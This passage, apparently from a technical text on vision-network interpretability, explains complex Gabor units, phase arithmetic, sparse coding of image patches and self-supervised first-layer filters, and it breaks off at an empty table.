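Colour-contrast detectors also have opposites. Olah and colleagues point out that moving both hues of such a detector halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as rotating the filter by 180 degrees. Either change turns a green-purple detector into a purple-green one. Rotating an odd Gabor filter by 180 degrees likewise gives its negative.

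### Complex Gabor units

The second layer, conv2d1, is a 1×1 convolution, so each of its 64 units combines first-layer responses at a single position, with one weight for each first-layer map. Each unit has 64 weights, compared with 1,200 for a second-layer filter in AlexNet, so one can see directly from the weights which edge detectors excite it.

The OpenAI team named one family of units in this layer complex Gabor units, after the complex cells of the visual cortex. Each has positive weights on several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including filters that detect the same pattern with light and dark swapped. If a unit has a weight of 1 on both Ng's light-to-dark filter and its negative, it outputs 30 for a step of 10 in either direction. With weights of 1 and 0.8, it still detects both edges, but outputs 30 for light-to-dark and 24 for dark-to-light.

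A complex Gabor unit for vertical edges therefore responds to both the left and right edges of the dark mug in a single map, and it keeps responding along the edge of the grey mug where the polarity switches.

The weights on similar orientations may partly reflect how few filters there are. If all 28 Gabor filters formed opposite pairs, the layer would have 14 patterns. If each pattern had a partner shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, only seven combinations of orientation and frequency would remain. If all seven had the same frequency, their orientations would be about 26 degrees apart on average. A unit that combines several phases may therefore have to use some filters at a neighbouring orientation.

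### The arithmetic of phase

Suppose a long pattern of stripes lies under a Gabor filter of the same orientation and wavelength. The filter's response before the ReLU is approximately

z = A cos p

where A depends on the contrast and p is the phase of the stripes relative to the filter. At p = 0 the light stripes lie exactly under the positive weights. Moving the pattern by a quarter of a wavelength changes p by 90 degrees, and exchanging light and dark changes it by 180 degrees.

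A single filter with a ReLU gives max(0, A cos p), which is zero for half of all phases, from 90 to 270 degrees. The negated filter gives max(0, −A cos p) and responds only in that range. Their sum, A|cos p|, is the same for both polarities but is still zero at 90 and 270 degrees, where the boundaries between light and dark stripes lie under the centres of the filter's stripes and the products of weights and pixel values cancel.

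A pair shifted by a quarter of a cycle fills these gaps. It gives A|sin p|, so the four filters together give

A(|cos p| + |sin p|)

This is always between A and √2 · A (about 1.41A). The table gives the responses for A = 1.

| Phase p | One filter | Opposite pair | Two pairs, a quarter-cycle apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
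| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Trained networks contain both odd and even filters, which differ in phase by 90 degrees. Bertoni and colleagues kept the 48 filters in their network that Gabor functions fitted best and could sort them into these two types.

InceptionV1 also fills the gaps by keeping only the largest response in each 3×3 neighbourhood of a map between conv2d0 and conv2d1. Neighbouring responses come from filter positions 2 pixels apart, so for vertical stripes with a wavelength of 8 pixels their phases differ by 90 degrees. After this pooling, a single filter gives no response only at exactly 180 degrees, and the responses of an opposite pair add up to between A and 2A. If the wavelength is 4 pixels, neighbouring phases differ by 180 degrees, so pooling turns a single filter's response into A|cos p|, and its negative produces the same pooled map. This works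 because stripes repeat. An isolated edge has no reversed copy half a wavelength away, so a unit that responds to such edges regardless of polarity still needs filters of both signs.

### The energy model and the ReLU as a phase filter

Neuroscientists use similar arithmetic to explain complex cells. Their standard account is the energy model, which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trace to Adelson and Bergen's work in 1985. It takes an even and an odd filter with the same orientation and frequency, squares both responses and adds them:

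(A cos p)² + (A sin p)² = A²

The result doesn't depend on phase. Two filters are enough because squaring a negative response makes it positive. If a ReLU came before the square, the model would also need the negative of each filter, which again makes four filters.

A complex Gabor unit in InceptionV1 adds the rectified responses without squaring them. With two exact pairs, its input varies with phase from 21 per cent below its average to 11 per cent above. The input is also proportional to contrast, whereas the energy A² quadruples when contrast doubles.

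*Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mallat, Zhang and Rochette, 2019) describes the ReLU as a filter on phase. It treats the ordinary response as the real part of a complex number, which is its size times cos p, where p is its phase. The ReLU leaves the size unchanged and replaces cos p with max(cos p, 0), so it passes phases within 90 degrees of the filter's own and blocks the others. An absolute value replaces cos p with |cos p|, which removes the sign.

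Their calculation also shows why adding filters smooths the response. One can write the rectified cosine as a sum of waves:

max(0, cos p) = 1/π + ½ cos p + (2/3π) cos 2p − (2/15π) cos 4p + …

For the opposite filter, p increases by 180 degrees, which reverses the sign of cos p and leaves every other term unchanged. Adding the two filters' responses therefore cancels the cos p term, while subtracting them leaves only that term, which is the original signed response. Adding a second pair, shifted by a quarter-cycle, also cancels the cos 2p term, so the first remaining variation is the small cos 4p term.

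Only the cos p term distinguishes the two polarities. When a later unit combines rectified filters of one orientation and frequency, the difference between its input for a pattern and its input for the reversed pattern is therefore always a plain cosine of the phase, whatever the weights. Mallat and colleagues prove that weighted sums over many phases can respond to an arbitrarily narrow range of phases, together with the range 180 degrees away. A second-layer unit can therefore respond to a very precise edge position if it responds to both polarities, but not if it must respond to only one. This limit applies to the unit's input, before its own ReLU.

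### Two reasons for a pair

The OpenAI team used these gaps in phase to explain the negative filters. A single Gabor filter detects edges only at some offsets, and its negative detects them at the others, which makes complex Gabor units possible. The previous section explained that a ReLU network needs opposite filters to preserve the sign of a response. The two purposes seem contrary, since a complex Gabor unit discards that sign.

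They don't conflict, because only that unit's output lacks the sign. Both of the pair's maps are available to every unit in conv2d1, so other units can still distinguish the polarities.

However, the two explanations differ in the filters they require. Covering all phases doesn't require opposites. Three rectified filters with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees add up to between 0.87A and A. This sum varies less than the sum of two opposite pairs and uses one filter fewer. Like that sum, it doesn't depend on polarity. If complex Gabor units were the only reason for having several phases, training could have settled on such triplets.

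The triplet loses information. Stripes of strength 10 at a phase of 0 degrees produce outputs of 10, 0 and 0, and so do stripes of strength 10.35 at 15 degrees, so no later layer can distinguish the two patterns. For stripes of strength A and phase p, two opposite pairs a quarter-cycle apart give A cos p and A sin p with their signs, which determine the strength and phase exactly. This is a small case of the theorem by Puthawala and colleagues, with two input numbers and four ReLU outputs.

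Preserving information is therefore the better explanation of why the filters are near-negatives, and building complex Gabor units is one way the network uses them. Neither argument shows what caused the pairs to form during training. The CReLU networks of Shang and colleagues could provide a test. Each of their filters already outputs both polarities, and they had no more opposites than random filters, but smooth complex units would still need filters a quarter-cycle apart. Pairing similarity can't detect such filters, because the cosine between an even and an odd filter is zero.

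### Polarity after the second layer

The second layer also has units that keep polarity. Ordinary Gabor units are one of the eight families that Dey and colleagues list in conv2d1. The others include complex Gabor, colour-contrast, low-frequency and hatch-texture units.

They also looked for the properties that account for most of the variation in each layer's activity. They recorded the responses at one random position in each of a million ImageNet photographs. They then used independent component analysis, which separates a mixture of signals into statistically independent parts, to find 16 components per layer. For each component they synthesised 32 images to show what changed along it. One conv2d0 component was phase, and along it dark-to-light edges turned into light-to-dark edges. They also found phase among the conv2d1 components, so not all of that layer's units discard polarity.

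Dey and colleagues first tested the method on 28 artificial Gabor filters, and it correctly recovered their frequency, angle and phase. For InceptionV1 they had to judge the images by eye, using the OpenAI families as a guide to what to expect. They warn that this risks confirmation bias.

Later layers combine both kinds of unit to detect shapes. Olah and colleagues show a small-circle detector that takes input from complex Gabor units and is excited by short edges along the circle's outline. It can therefore respond to both light and dark circles. They also show a horizontal line detector that is excited by colour contrasts across the line, whatever the hues, and inhibited by contrasts along it. By the fifth layer, boundary detectors mostly respond to a change in colour or texture in either direction.

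### Photographic negatives

If a network relied only on such units, replacing an image with its negative would hardly affect the network. The negative changes each pixel value x to 1 − x. If a filter has no bias and its weights add up to zero, this reverses the sign of every response. Two exactly opposite filters therefore swap activation maps, and the response of a complex Gabor unit that weights the two maps equally stays the same.

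In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on negatives, using handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. They also asked ten people to classify the traffic signs.

| Images | Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
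| Digits | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Digits, with shifted and mirrored training images | LeNet-5 | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer VGG | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9-layer VGG | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Signs, colour | 8-layer VGG | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Signs, greyscale | 8-layer VGG | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| Signs, colour | people | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| Signs, greyscale | people | 98.00% | 96.41% |

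Random guessing would give about 4 per cent accuracy on the traffic signs, so the networks recognised little in the negatives, which people read almost perfectly. Accuracy fell just as far on greyscale signs, so unfamiliar colours can't be the main reason for the drop.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the better results on CIFAR-10 to the dataset's variety. Birds and cars come in many colours, so a network has to ignore some colour differences to classify them. A traffic sign always has the same light and dark areas, and an MNIST digit is always a light stroke on a dark background. A vertical stroke in a digit has a dark-to-light edge on its left and a light-to-dark edge on its right. Its negative has the same two edges in reverse order. The first-layer detectors all still find edges, but the later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training. Mirrored training images don't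 help, because the mirror image of a light stroke is still a light stroke.

A negative also changes the brightness of flat areas, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure edge polarity alone. Le and Kayal's units, which did much better on negatives, are insensitive to both average brightness and polarity, so their results don't separate the two effects either.

A network can learn to treat an image and its negative as the same thing or as different things, depending on its training, according to *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). A small VGG network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs classified 38.7 per cent of negatives correctly. The same design reached 78.5 per cent after training on photographs and negatives together. In another experiment, the negatives had different labels from the originals, so the same shapes appeared in two classes and the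 network couldn't separate them by shape alone. It then gave 75.7 per cent of new negatives their changed label and 4.2 per cent their true one.

These tests used small networks and small images. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test ImageNet, where they thought turning an image into its negative might change its correct label because many of the categories are so similar. Their results therefore don't measure how much InceptionV1 depends on polarity.

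A negative also reverses all the signs at once, so neighbouring edges with opposite polarities still have opposite polarities. Mallat and colleagues note that individually changing the signs of wavelet responses (the responses of localised, wave-shaped filters) destroys the geometric structure of an image. The relative polarity of edges may therefore matter more than which side of any one edge is lighter, and people may recognise negatives so easily because relative polarity stays the same.

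### Features that no single unit represents

The OpenAI families assign each unit to one kind of pattern, but some units respond to several unrelated ones. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of a layer's responses at one position, x, as

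x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed combination of units, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i. Training penalises large strengths, so only a few features are active at a time. Gorton trained autoencoders on the same five layers that the OpenAI team sorted, with twice as many features as units for conv2d0 and four times as many for conv2d1.

The OpenAI team had been unable to categorise unit 44 in conv2d1, but the autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. The unit therefore helps to represent both brightness gradients, which have a polarity, and complex Gabor features, whose responses depend little on it. As a result, counting the units in each family underestimates how widely complex Gabor responses occur, and the weights on a single unit don't always show whether a later layer uses polarity.

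Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples without testing systematically how typical they are. The autoencoder's features also depend on its settings. It split a fifth-layer unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations into three features, one for each curve and one for both. With a stronger penalty, the feature for both curves shrank and the other two grew, so the combined feature was probably a flaw in the decomposition.

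Fel and colleagues object to the assumption that each feature is a single direction, dᵢ, with one strength. They group directions into blocks and let a whole block switch on or off. One of their methods applies the following rule to the list of numbers z in a block:

z → max(1 − θ/‖z‖, 0) · z

Block soft-thresholding sets a block to zero if its norm is below the threshold θ and scales down the others, keeping the ratios between their numbers. For example, if a block holds the signed responses of an even and an odd filter, (3, 4), its norm is 5, the square root of the energy in the energy model. With θ = 2, the block becomes (1.8, 2.4), which is weaker but has the same phase. The norm indicates that an edge is present, and the ratio and signs of the responses indicate its position and polarity. Applying a ReLU to each response would set any negative one to zero and lose some of this information.

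On artificial data made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes, the block methods recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each component. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent, because it split the shapes into separate directions. Fel and colleagues then applied block methods to InceptionV1, whose curve detectors earlier work had treated as separate units for separate orientations. They found that these detectors all draw on one continuous set of curve responses. Gabor filters fit the same description, since two opposite pairs a quarter-cycle apart sample a circle of phases at four points.

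## Sparse coding: edge filters learned from image patches alone

Gorton's sparse autoencoders split the responses inside a trained classifier into a few active features at a time. Sparse coding, an older method based on the same idea, works directly on pixels. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) used sparse coding to learn edge filters from small patches of photographs, without labels, a classification task or a deep network.

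### Learning from ten photographs

The data were ten photographs of natural scenery in the American Northwest, each 512×512 pixels. Olshausen and Field filtered them and then took patches of 16×16 pixels. The filtering multiplied the strength of each spatial frequency f, in cycles per picture, by

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/200)⁴)

Without this step, the strong coarse patterns in natural images would dominate the error that training reduces. The factor f makes the frequencies roughly equal in strength, which is a form of whitening. The exponential weakens the finest patterns, which a square pixel grid distorts.

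The method describes each patch as a sum of patterns:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the value of the patch at column x and row y, φᵢ is one of 192 patterns, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The patterns are the same for every patch, but the coefficients differ. Training adjusts the patterns to reduce the cost

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

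The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over all pixels. The second is a penalty on active coefficients, with weight λ and scaling constant σ. For S, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), with similar results. They chose these functions to favour a few large coefficients over many small ones with the same sum of squares.

Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program keeps the patterns fixed and finds the coefficients with the lowest cost. After every 100 patches, it changes each pattern by a small amount,

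Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩

where Î is the reconstructed patch, η is the step size and the angle brackets stand for an average over patches. Suppose a pattern has positive coefficients in patches whose reconstructions are too dark in the top left corner. The update then makes the pattern lighter in that corner.

Hoyer (2002) notes in *Non-negative sparse coding* that doubling every pattern and halving every coefficient gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. Minimizing the cost function alone would therefore make the patterns grow without limit. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the norm of each pattern so that all the coefficients kept the same variance.

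The patterns started as random numbers and became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. Apart from a few coarse ones, nearly all of them had become small, oriented and selective for a narrow range of frequencies. On average they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells in the visual cortex, and covered 1.1 octaves (doublings of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the variance of the images.

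These patterns are building blocks, but they also act as filters. To find aᵢ, the program starts with the ordinary filter response, Σ φᵢ(x, y) I(x, y), and subtracts the part that other active patterns account for. Olshausen and Field mapped how each coefficient responded to single spots of light, and the maps were very similar to the patterns. The match is not exact, because competition between overlapping patterns makes the coefficients somewhat more selective than plain filter responses. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) suggests that this could explain the slight departures from linearity in real simple cells.

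### Why a contour needs few edges but many waves

A row of eight pixels shows why the penalty favours edges. The row 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 has a mean of 3.75. Without the mean, seven cosine waves can describe it, with between half a cycle and three and a half cycles across the row. A step with its boundary in the same place can describe it too. If every pattern has norm 1, the coefficients are:

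| Patterns | Coefficients | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven waves | 11.8, 4.6, −1.7, −3.5, −1.2, 1.9, 2.4 | 187.5 | 27.1 |
| One step | 13.7 | 187.5 | 13.7 |

Both descriptions are exact, so neither has any reconstruction error. With |x| as the penalty, however, the waves cost twice as much.

Seven steps, one for each possible position of the boundary, can also describe every row of eight pixels apart from its mean, so the steps don't need a larger collection of patterns than the waves. But some rows need more steps than waves. For example, a row that contains only the slowest wave needs one wave coefficient but all seven steps. Which collection describes the images with fewer coefficients therefore depends on whether they contain contours or waves.

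Olshausen and Field tested this with artificial images. The method learned gratings from images made by adding a few gratings together, and single pixels from images made of a few scattered pixels. The cost function favours whatever patterns describe the training images with few active coefficients, rather than edges in particular. In photographs of natural scenery, these patterns turned out to be short edges and lines.

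The patterns are short probably because real contours bend, end and cross one another. A straight edge spanning a whole patch would fit few contours, while a short one can fit part of almost any contour. Whitening also makes edges more local by turning a step between two flat areas into a light band next to a dark band, both fading with distance from the boundary.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis is the standard method for describing data with fewer numbers. The first principal component of a set of patches is the pattern of norm 1 whose coefficient varies most from patch to patch. Each later component is the pattern of norm 1 whose coefficient varies most among those at right angles to all the earlier components.

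Olshausen and Field calculated all 64 components of 8×8 patches. The components were wave patterns that extended over the whole patch, ordered roughly from coarse to fine. Reconstructions that use only the first few are all blurred.

Principal components can't reveal edges because they depend only on how strongly pairs of pixels vary together. These correlations determine the average strength of each wave in the images, but not its phase. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) explain in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* that an edge consists of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place. Olshausen and Field report that images with the same wave strengths as photographs but random phases, which look like cloudy noise, have principal components that look identical to those of photographs. Some of the first components look oriented, but only because they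 combine a few coarse waves.

Principal component analysis finds one small set of patterns that works as well as possible for all patches together, while sparse coding keeps a large set and uses a different small part of it for each patch.

### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski found similar filters using a different requirement, that the filters' responses should be statistically independent. This means that the response of one filter gives no information about the others.

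Independence is a stricter condition than zero correlation. In the table above, a single step made all seven waves respond. If the step can have either polarity and any position, the signs of the wave coefficients vary, so the coefficients may be uncorrelated. They are still not independent, because a strong response from one wave makes strong responses from the others more likely.

The method calculates the responses as u = Wx, where x is the list of pixel values in a patch and each row of the matrix W is a filter. It then passes the responses through a sigmoid and adjusts W to make the outputs as informative as possible. When the responses are usually near zero and occasionally large, this adjustment also tends to make them independent of one another.

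Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four scenes with trees and leaves. The resulting filters were local and mostly oriented. The few exceptions included some small checkerboards and one filter that responded to average brightness.

They measured sparseness by kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when most values are close to zero and a few are very large. The average kurtosis was 10.0 for the independent components, 3.7 for the principal components and 4.5 for filters that only whiten the patch. The whitening filters had a centre one pixel wide and a surround of the opposite sign, so they were local but had no orientation. Removing correlations can therefore produce filters that are either waves across the whole patch or tiny spots, while the stricter requirement of independence produced edge filters.

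The two methods agree because they are formally related, as Olshausen (1996) showed in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*. The penalty S can be read as an assumption about how often each coefficient value occurs, and Bell and Sejnowski's sigmoid encodes a similar one. The two results are therefore closer to two versions of one finding than to independent confirmations.

### One filter for both polarities

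A coefficient in sparse coding can be negative. If a light-to-dark pattern has a coefficient of 5 for an edge, it has a coefficient of −5 for the same edge with light and dark exchanged. Each of the three penalties has the same value for x and −x, so both edges receive the same penalty.

The sign of the pattern itself is therefore arbitrary. Changing φ to −φ and reversing the sign of its coefficient in every patch leaves both the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. Whether a published sparse-coding filter looks light-to-dark or dark-to-light depends only on the random numbers training started from. Bell and Sejnowski also note that their method can't determine the scale of a component, including its sign.

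Adding a filter's opposite would not expand what a sparse code can represent. If φ has coefficient a and −φ has coefficient b, their sum is (a − b)φ, which φ can produce alone. Bell and Sejnowski's method cannot learn exact opposites because it requires W to be invertible, and a matrix with one row equal to the negative of another is not. On whitened patches, its filters are also roughly at right angles to one another, so their cosines are close to 0. The lack of opposite pairs among these filters therefore comes from the method and isn't evidence about images.

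Barrett, Denève and Machens (2013), in *Positive sparse coding of natural images*, see two problems with this as a theory of simple cells: the cells respond to only one polarity, and the theory needs negative firing rates, which cells can't have.

### When coefficients can't be negative

Hoyer defined non-negative sparse coding in 2002. It minimises

½ ‖X − AS‖² + λ Σ Sᵢⱼ

where the columns of X are the patches, the columns of A are the patterns, each with norm 1, and S now stands for the table of coefficients. No entry in any of the three may be below zero, so the method can only add patterns and never subtract them.

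For a single pattern w and a patch x, this cost is lowest when the coefficient is max(0, w · x − λ), which is a ReLU with a bias of −λ. With λ = 20, a filter response of −30 gives a coefficient of 0, but would give −10 if coefficients could be negative. When several patterns overlap, each coefficient also depends on the others, unlike the filter outputs in a convolutional layer.

Whitened photographs contain negative values, which this method can't use directly. For a closely related method, Hoyer split every pixel value into an ON number and an OFF number in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004). The retina does roughly the same, and CReLU splits a response in the same way. A 12×12 patch then becomes a list of 288 numbers (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, *Natural Image Statistics*, 2009). A pattern has ON weights and OFF weights, and subtracting the OFF weights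 from the ON weights gives its picture, which can contain both light and dark. Exchanging light and dark in a patch swaps its ON and OFF numbers.

Hoyer first required only that no number be negative. The result was a set of round blobs with no orientation. He then also required each coefficient to be sparse across the patches, with a value of 0.85 on the scale

sparseness = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

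which runs from 0, when all n values are equal in size, to 1, when only one isn't zero. For example, with 10,000 patches, a pattern that is equally active in 251 of them and absent from the rest has a sparseness of 0.85. With this requirement, the method learned oriented edges and lines.

Sparsity and sign therefore have separate effects:

| Coefficients | No sparsity requirement | Sparsity requirement |
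|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | waves across the whole patch (principal components) | edges and lines, each serving both polarities |
| Never negative | round blobs | edges and lines, each serving one polarity |

The comparison is approximate, because the four experiments also differed in their patches and preprocessing.

Barrett and colleagues give the most direct evidence for the entry at the bottom right. They trained a sparse code on natural images using only positive coefficients, and each unit became selective for polarity as well as orientation. In the figure with their abstract, the filters on the left have the opposite polarity to those on the right. Lian, Grayden and colleagues (2019) report a compatible result in *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*. Their model of the path from the eye to the cortex was more detailed, with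 separate ON and OFF inputs and no negative firing rates. After the model was trained on natural images, a stimulus that excited one of its simple cells inhibited that cell when light and dark were swapped.

### How far this supports the ReLU explanation

These results fit the view that networks with ReLUs form opposite pairs because a ReLU discards negative responses. The filters were learned without a classifier, so the need for a second filter doesn't depend on labels or on the later layers of a network.

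Banning negative coefficients isn't enough to produce opposite pairs, though. The three Gabor filters from the previous section, with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, add up to zero, so the reverse of the first equals the sum of the other two. Positive coefficients can therefore represent both polarities without an opposite pair. But the reversed pattern then needs two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2, while an exact opposite would need only one, for a penalty of 1. If both polarities of an edge are common in the training images, having a pattern for each reduces the total penalty.

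Hoyer demonstrated the same effect with simpler images. He built 3×3 images from six single bars and four double bars. Two single bars add up to a double bar, so the six single bars are enough to describe every image perfectly. Without a sparsity penalty, the non-negative method never found all ten patterns, however many he allowed it. With the penalty it found all ten, because using one double bar adds a smaller penalty than using two single bars.

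Even if both polarities occur, the filters may not form near-exact pairs. A non-negative code needs light-to-dark and dark-to-light filters at every orientation and position, but the two sets don't have to line up. A dark-to-light filter could lie two pixels away from the nearest light-to-dark one, or have a slightly different orientation. Shang and colleagues' pairing similarity would measure how closely they match. Training a signed and a non-negative code on the same patches and comparing their cosines would test for pairing without a change of architecture confounding the result.

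Hyvärinen and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the usefulness of non-negative models for finding features was still to be explored. In a model of a later stage of vision, they found that banning negative values made little difference. The input to that stage was the responses of complex cells, which no longer carry polarity, so there were probably few opposites left to separate.

### What the researcher chooses

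Olshausen and Field added the sparsity penalty themselves because they suspected that natural scenes have a sparse structure. The penalty is why their method produces edge filters and principal component analysis doesn't. AlexNet's training had no such penalty on its first-layer responses and didn't require the layer to reconstruct anything.

Preprocessing also affects what is learned. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly thin and fine, while Olshausen and Field's patterns covered a broad range of sizes. Part of the difference came from how the photographs were filtered, because when Bell and Sejnowski ran their own method on Olshausen and Field's filtered photographs, it found building blocks that were Gabor patches of several sizes. The number of patterns is another choice. Lian and colleagues note that the original sparse code lacked the unoriented filters that neuroscientists find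 in the cortex, and that these appeared in later work with many more units than pixels.

Unlike a convolutional filter, which is applied across the whole image, each pattern in a sparse code for patches has a fixed position, so representing the same edge two pixels to the right takes another pattern. Many of the 192 patterns differ mainly in position. Bell and Sejnowski explain that they found many fine filters because small filters need more copies to cover a patch. The share of edge filters in such a collection therefore isn't comparable with the share in AlexNet's first layer.

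Similar filters also don't show that a classifier learns by the same principle as sparse coding, because penalizing activity, requiring independence and reducing classification error on 1,000 object labels all produce oriented, Gabor-like filters. A classifier may use edges because they describe images efficiently, because they help to tell objects apart, or both. Deep networks trained without labels allow a closer comparison, since they can have the same architecture as a classifier.

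## One photograph: first-layer filters from self-supervised training

An edge detector can arise "without supervision" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a network such as AlexNet learns from human labels, but none of the labels describe edges. In the stricter sense, training uses no human labels. Sparse coding on ten photographs met the stricter standard, but it learned a single set of patterns rather than a deep network.

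Self-supervised learning trains a network without human labels, on tasks whose answers a program can work out from the images themselves. Training otherwise proceeds much as it does with labels. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, trained AlexNet on three such tasks, using altered copies of one photograph. The first layers were about as useful for recognising objects as the first layer of an AlexNet trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs.

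### Three tasks that need no labels

A bidirectional generative adversarial network (BiGAN) learns by producing images. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. An encoder learns roughly the reverse of the generator, turning an image into a list of numbers that describes it.

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network, RotNet, to identify the angle. The task has a definite answer because people usually take photographs the right way up. Gidaris and colleagues argue that a network has to recognise objects to tell which way up they belong.

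DeepCluster trains a network to predict categories derived from the network's own outputs. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) ran all the training images through a network and sorted its outputs into 10,000 groups by similarity. They trained the network to predict the group numbers as labels, then repeated the grouping and training. The process can start from random weights because even a random network's outputs contain some information. A classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of a random AlexNet is 12 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The method could fail by putting every image in one group, which would make the labels trivial to predict. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues refilled empty groups and drew training images evenly from all the groups.

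### From one image to 1.28 million

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images. Asano and colleagues kept one source image, generated the other 1,281,166 from it, and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

For each copy, their program rotates the source by up to 35 degrees in either direction and cuts out a random rectangle. The rectangle covers between a thousandth of the image and all of it, and its longer side is at most a third longer than its shorter side. The program mirrors half of the crops, randomly changes their brightness, contrast and saturation, shifts their hue slightly and resizes them all to the same square.

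The smallest crop from the main source, a 2560×1920-pixel photograph, is about 70 pixels on each side. RotNet and DeepCluster take images 256 pixels wide, so the program enlarges this crop 3.7 times but shrinks the full width of the photograph tenfold. The same contour is therefore sharp in one copy and blurred in another. Asano and colleagues also tried a 600×225-pixel drawing of animals and a photograph of mostly sky and sea.

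### The linear probe

A linear probe tests how useful a layer's outputs are. One freezes the layer, runs labelled images through it and trains a simple classifier on the outputs. For each category k, the classifier computes a score

sₖ = cₖ + Σₘ vₖₘ aₘ

where aₘ is the layer's output number m, and it chooses the category with the highest score. Training changes only the numbers v and c, so the labels influence the classifier but not the filters. Since the classifier can only add up weighted outputs, its accuracy depends heavily on what the layer has already extracted.

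For conv1, Asano and colleagues used max pooling to reduce each image to 9,600 numbers, 100 for each of the 96 filters. The table gives the probe's ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, after each convolutional layer.

| Network | Source images | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | 1,281,167 | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Random filters | 0 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
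| BiGAN | 1,281,167 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 28.0 |
| BiGAN | 1 | 20.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| RotNet | 1,281,167 | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| RotNet | 1 | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| DeepCluster | 1,281,167 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepCluster | 1 | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |

At conv1, all three networks trained on one photograph score slightly higher than the supervised network. At conv5 they reach only 16.0 to 21.9 per cent, with BiGAN barely better than a random network, while the supervised network reaches 50.5 per cent. Training on all of ImageNet's photographs without labels closes only part of that gap.

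The small lead at conv1 is probably not real. The figures for full supervision and random filters come from an earlier paper, and Asano and colleagues warn that details of the probe can change accuracy by a few points. Caron and colleagues list the same two figures as results for a single central crop of each test image. Asano and colleagues instead averaged predictions over ten crops, which usually raises accuracy.

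Another of their experiments allows a fairer comparison. They copied the first two layers of each one-photograph network into a new AlexNet and trained the whole network on ImageNet with labels. Its conv1 then scored 22.5 per cent with starting filters from BiGAN, 22.0 with those from RotNet and 21.8 with those from DeepCluster. Training with labels and a million more photographs therefore improved the first layer by only 1.1 to 2.1 points. The filters from one photograph are probably slightly worse than supervised filters, but far better than random ones.

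More source images didn't reliably improve conv1 either. With one, ten and a thousand images, RotNet scored 19.9, 19.6 and 21.0 per cent, and DeepCluster scored 20.7, 18.5 and 19.5 per cent.

The choice of image mattered somewhat. DeepCluster's conv1 still reached 18.9 per cent with the photograph of sky and sea, though Asano and colleagues point out that a network would learn nothing from a picture of a white wall. With the drawing, BiGAN scored 20.5 per cent, DeepCluster 19.7 and RotNet 17.8. Asano and colleagues suggest that RotNet did worse because light and shadow in a photograph show which way is up, even in small patches. Such a cue would depend on polarity. A ball lit from above is light at the top and dark at the bottom, and turning the picture by 180 degrees reverses this.

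### Which changes to the image matter

Asano and colleagues tested the alterations separately on CIFAR-10, using the drawing and a smaller network with four convolutional layers, the discriminator of a generative adversarial network. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the discriminator's first and last convolutional layers.

| Training | conv1 | conv4 |
|---|---|---|
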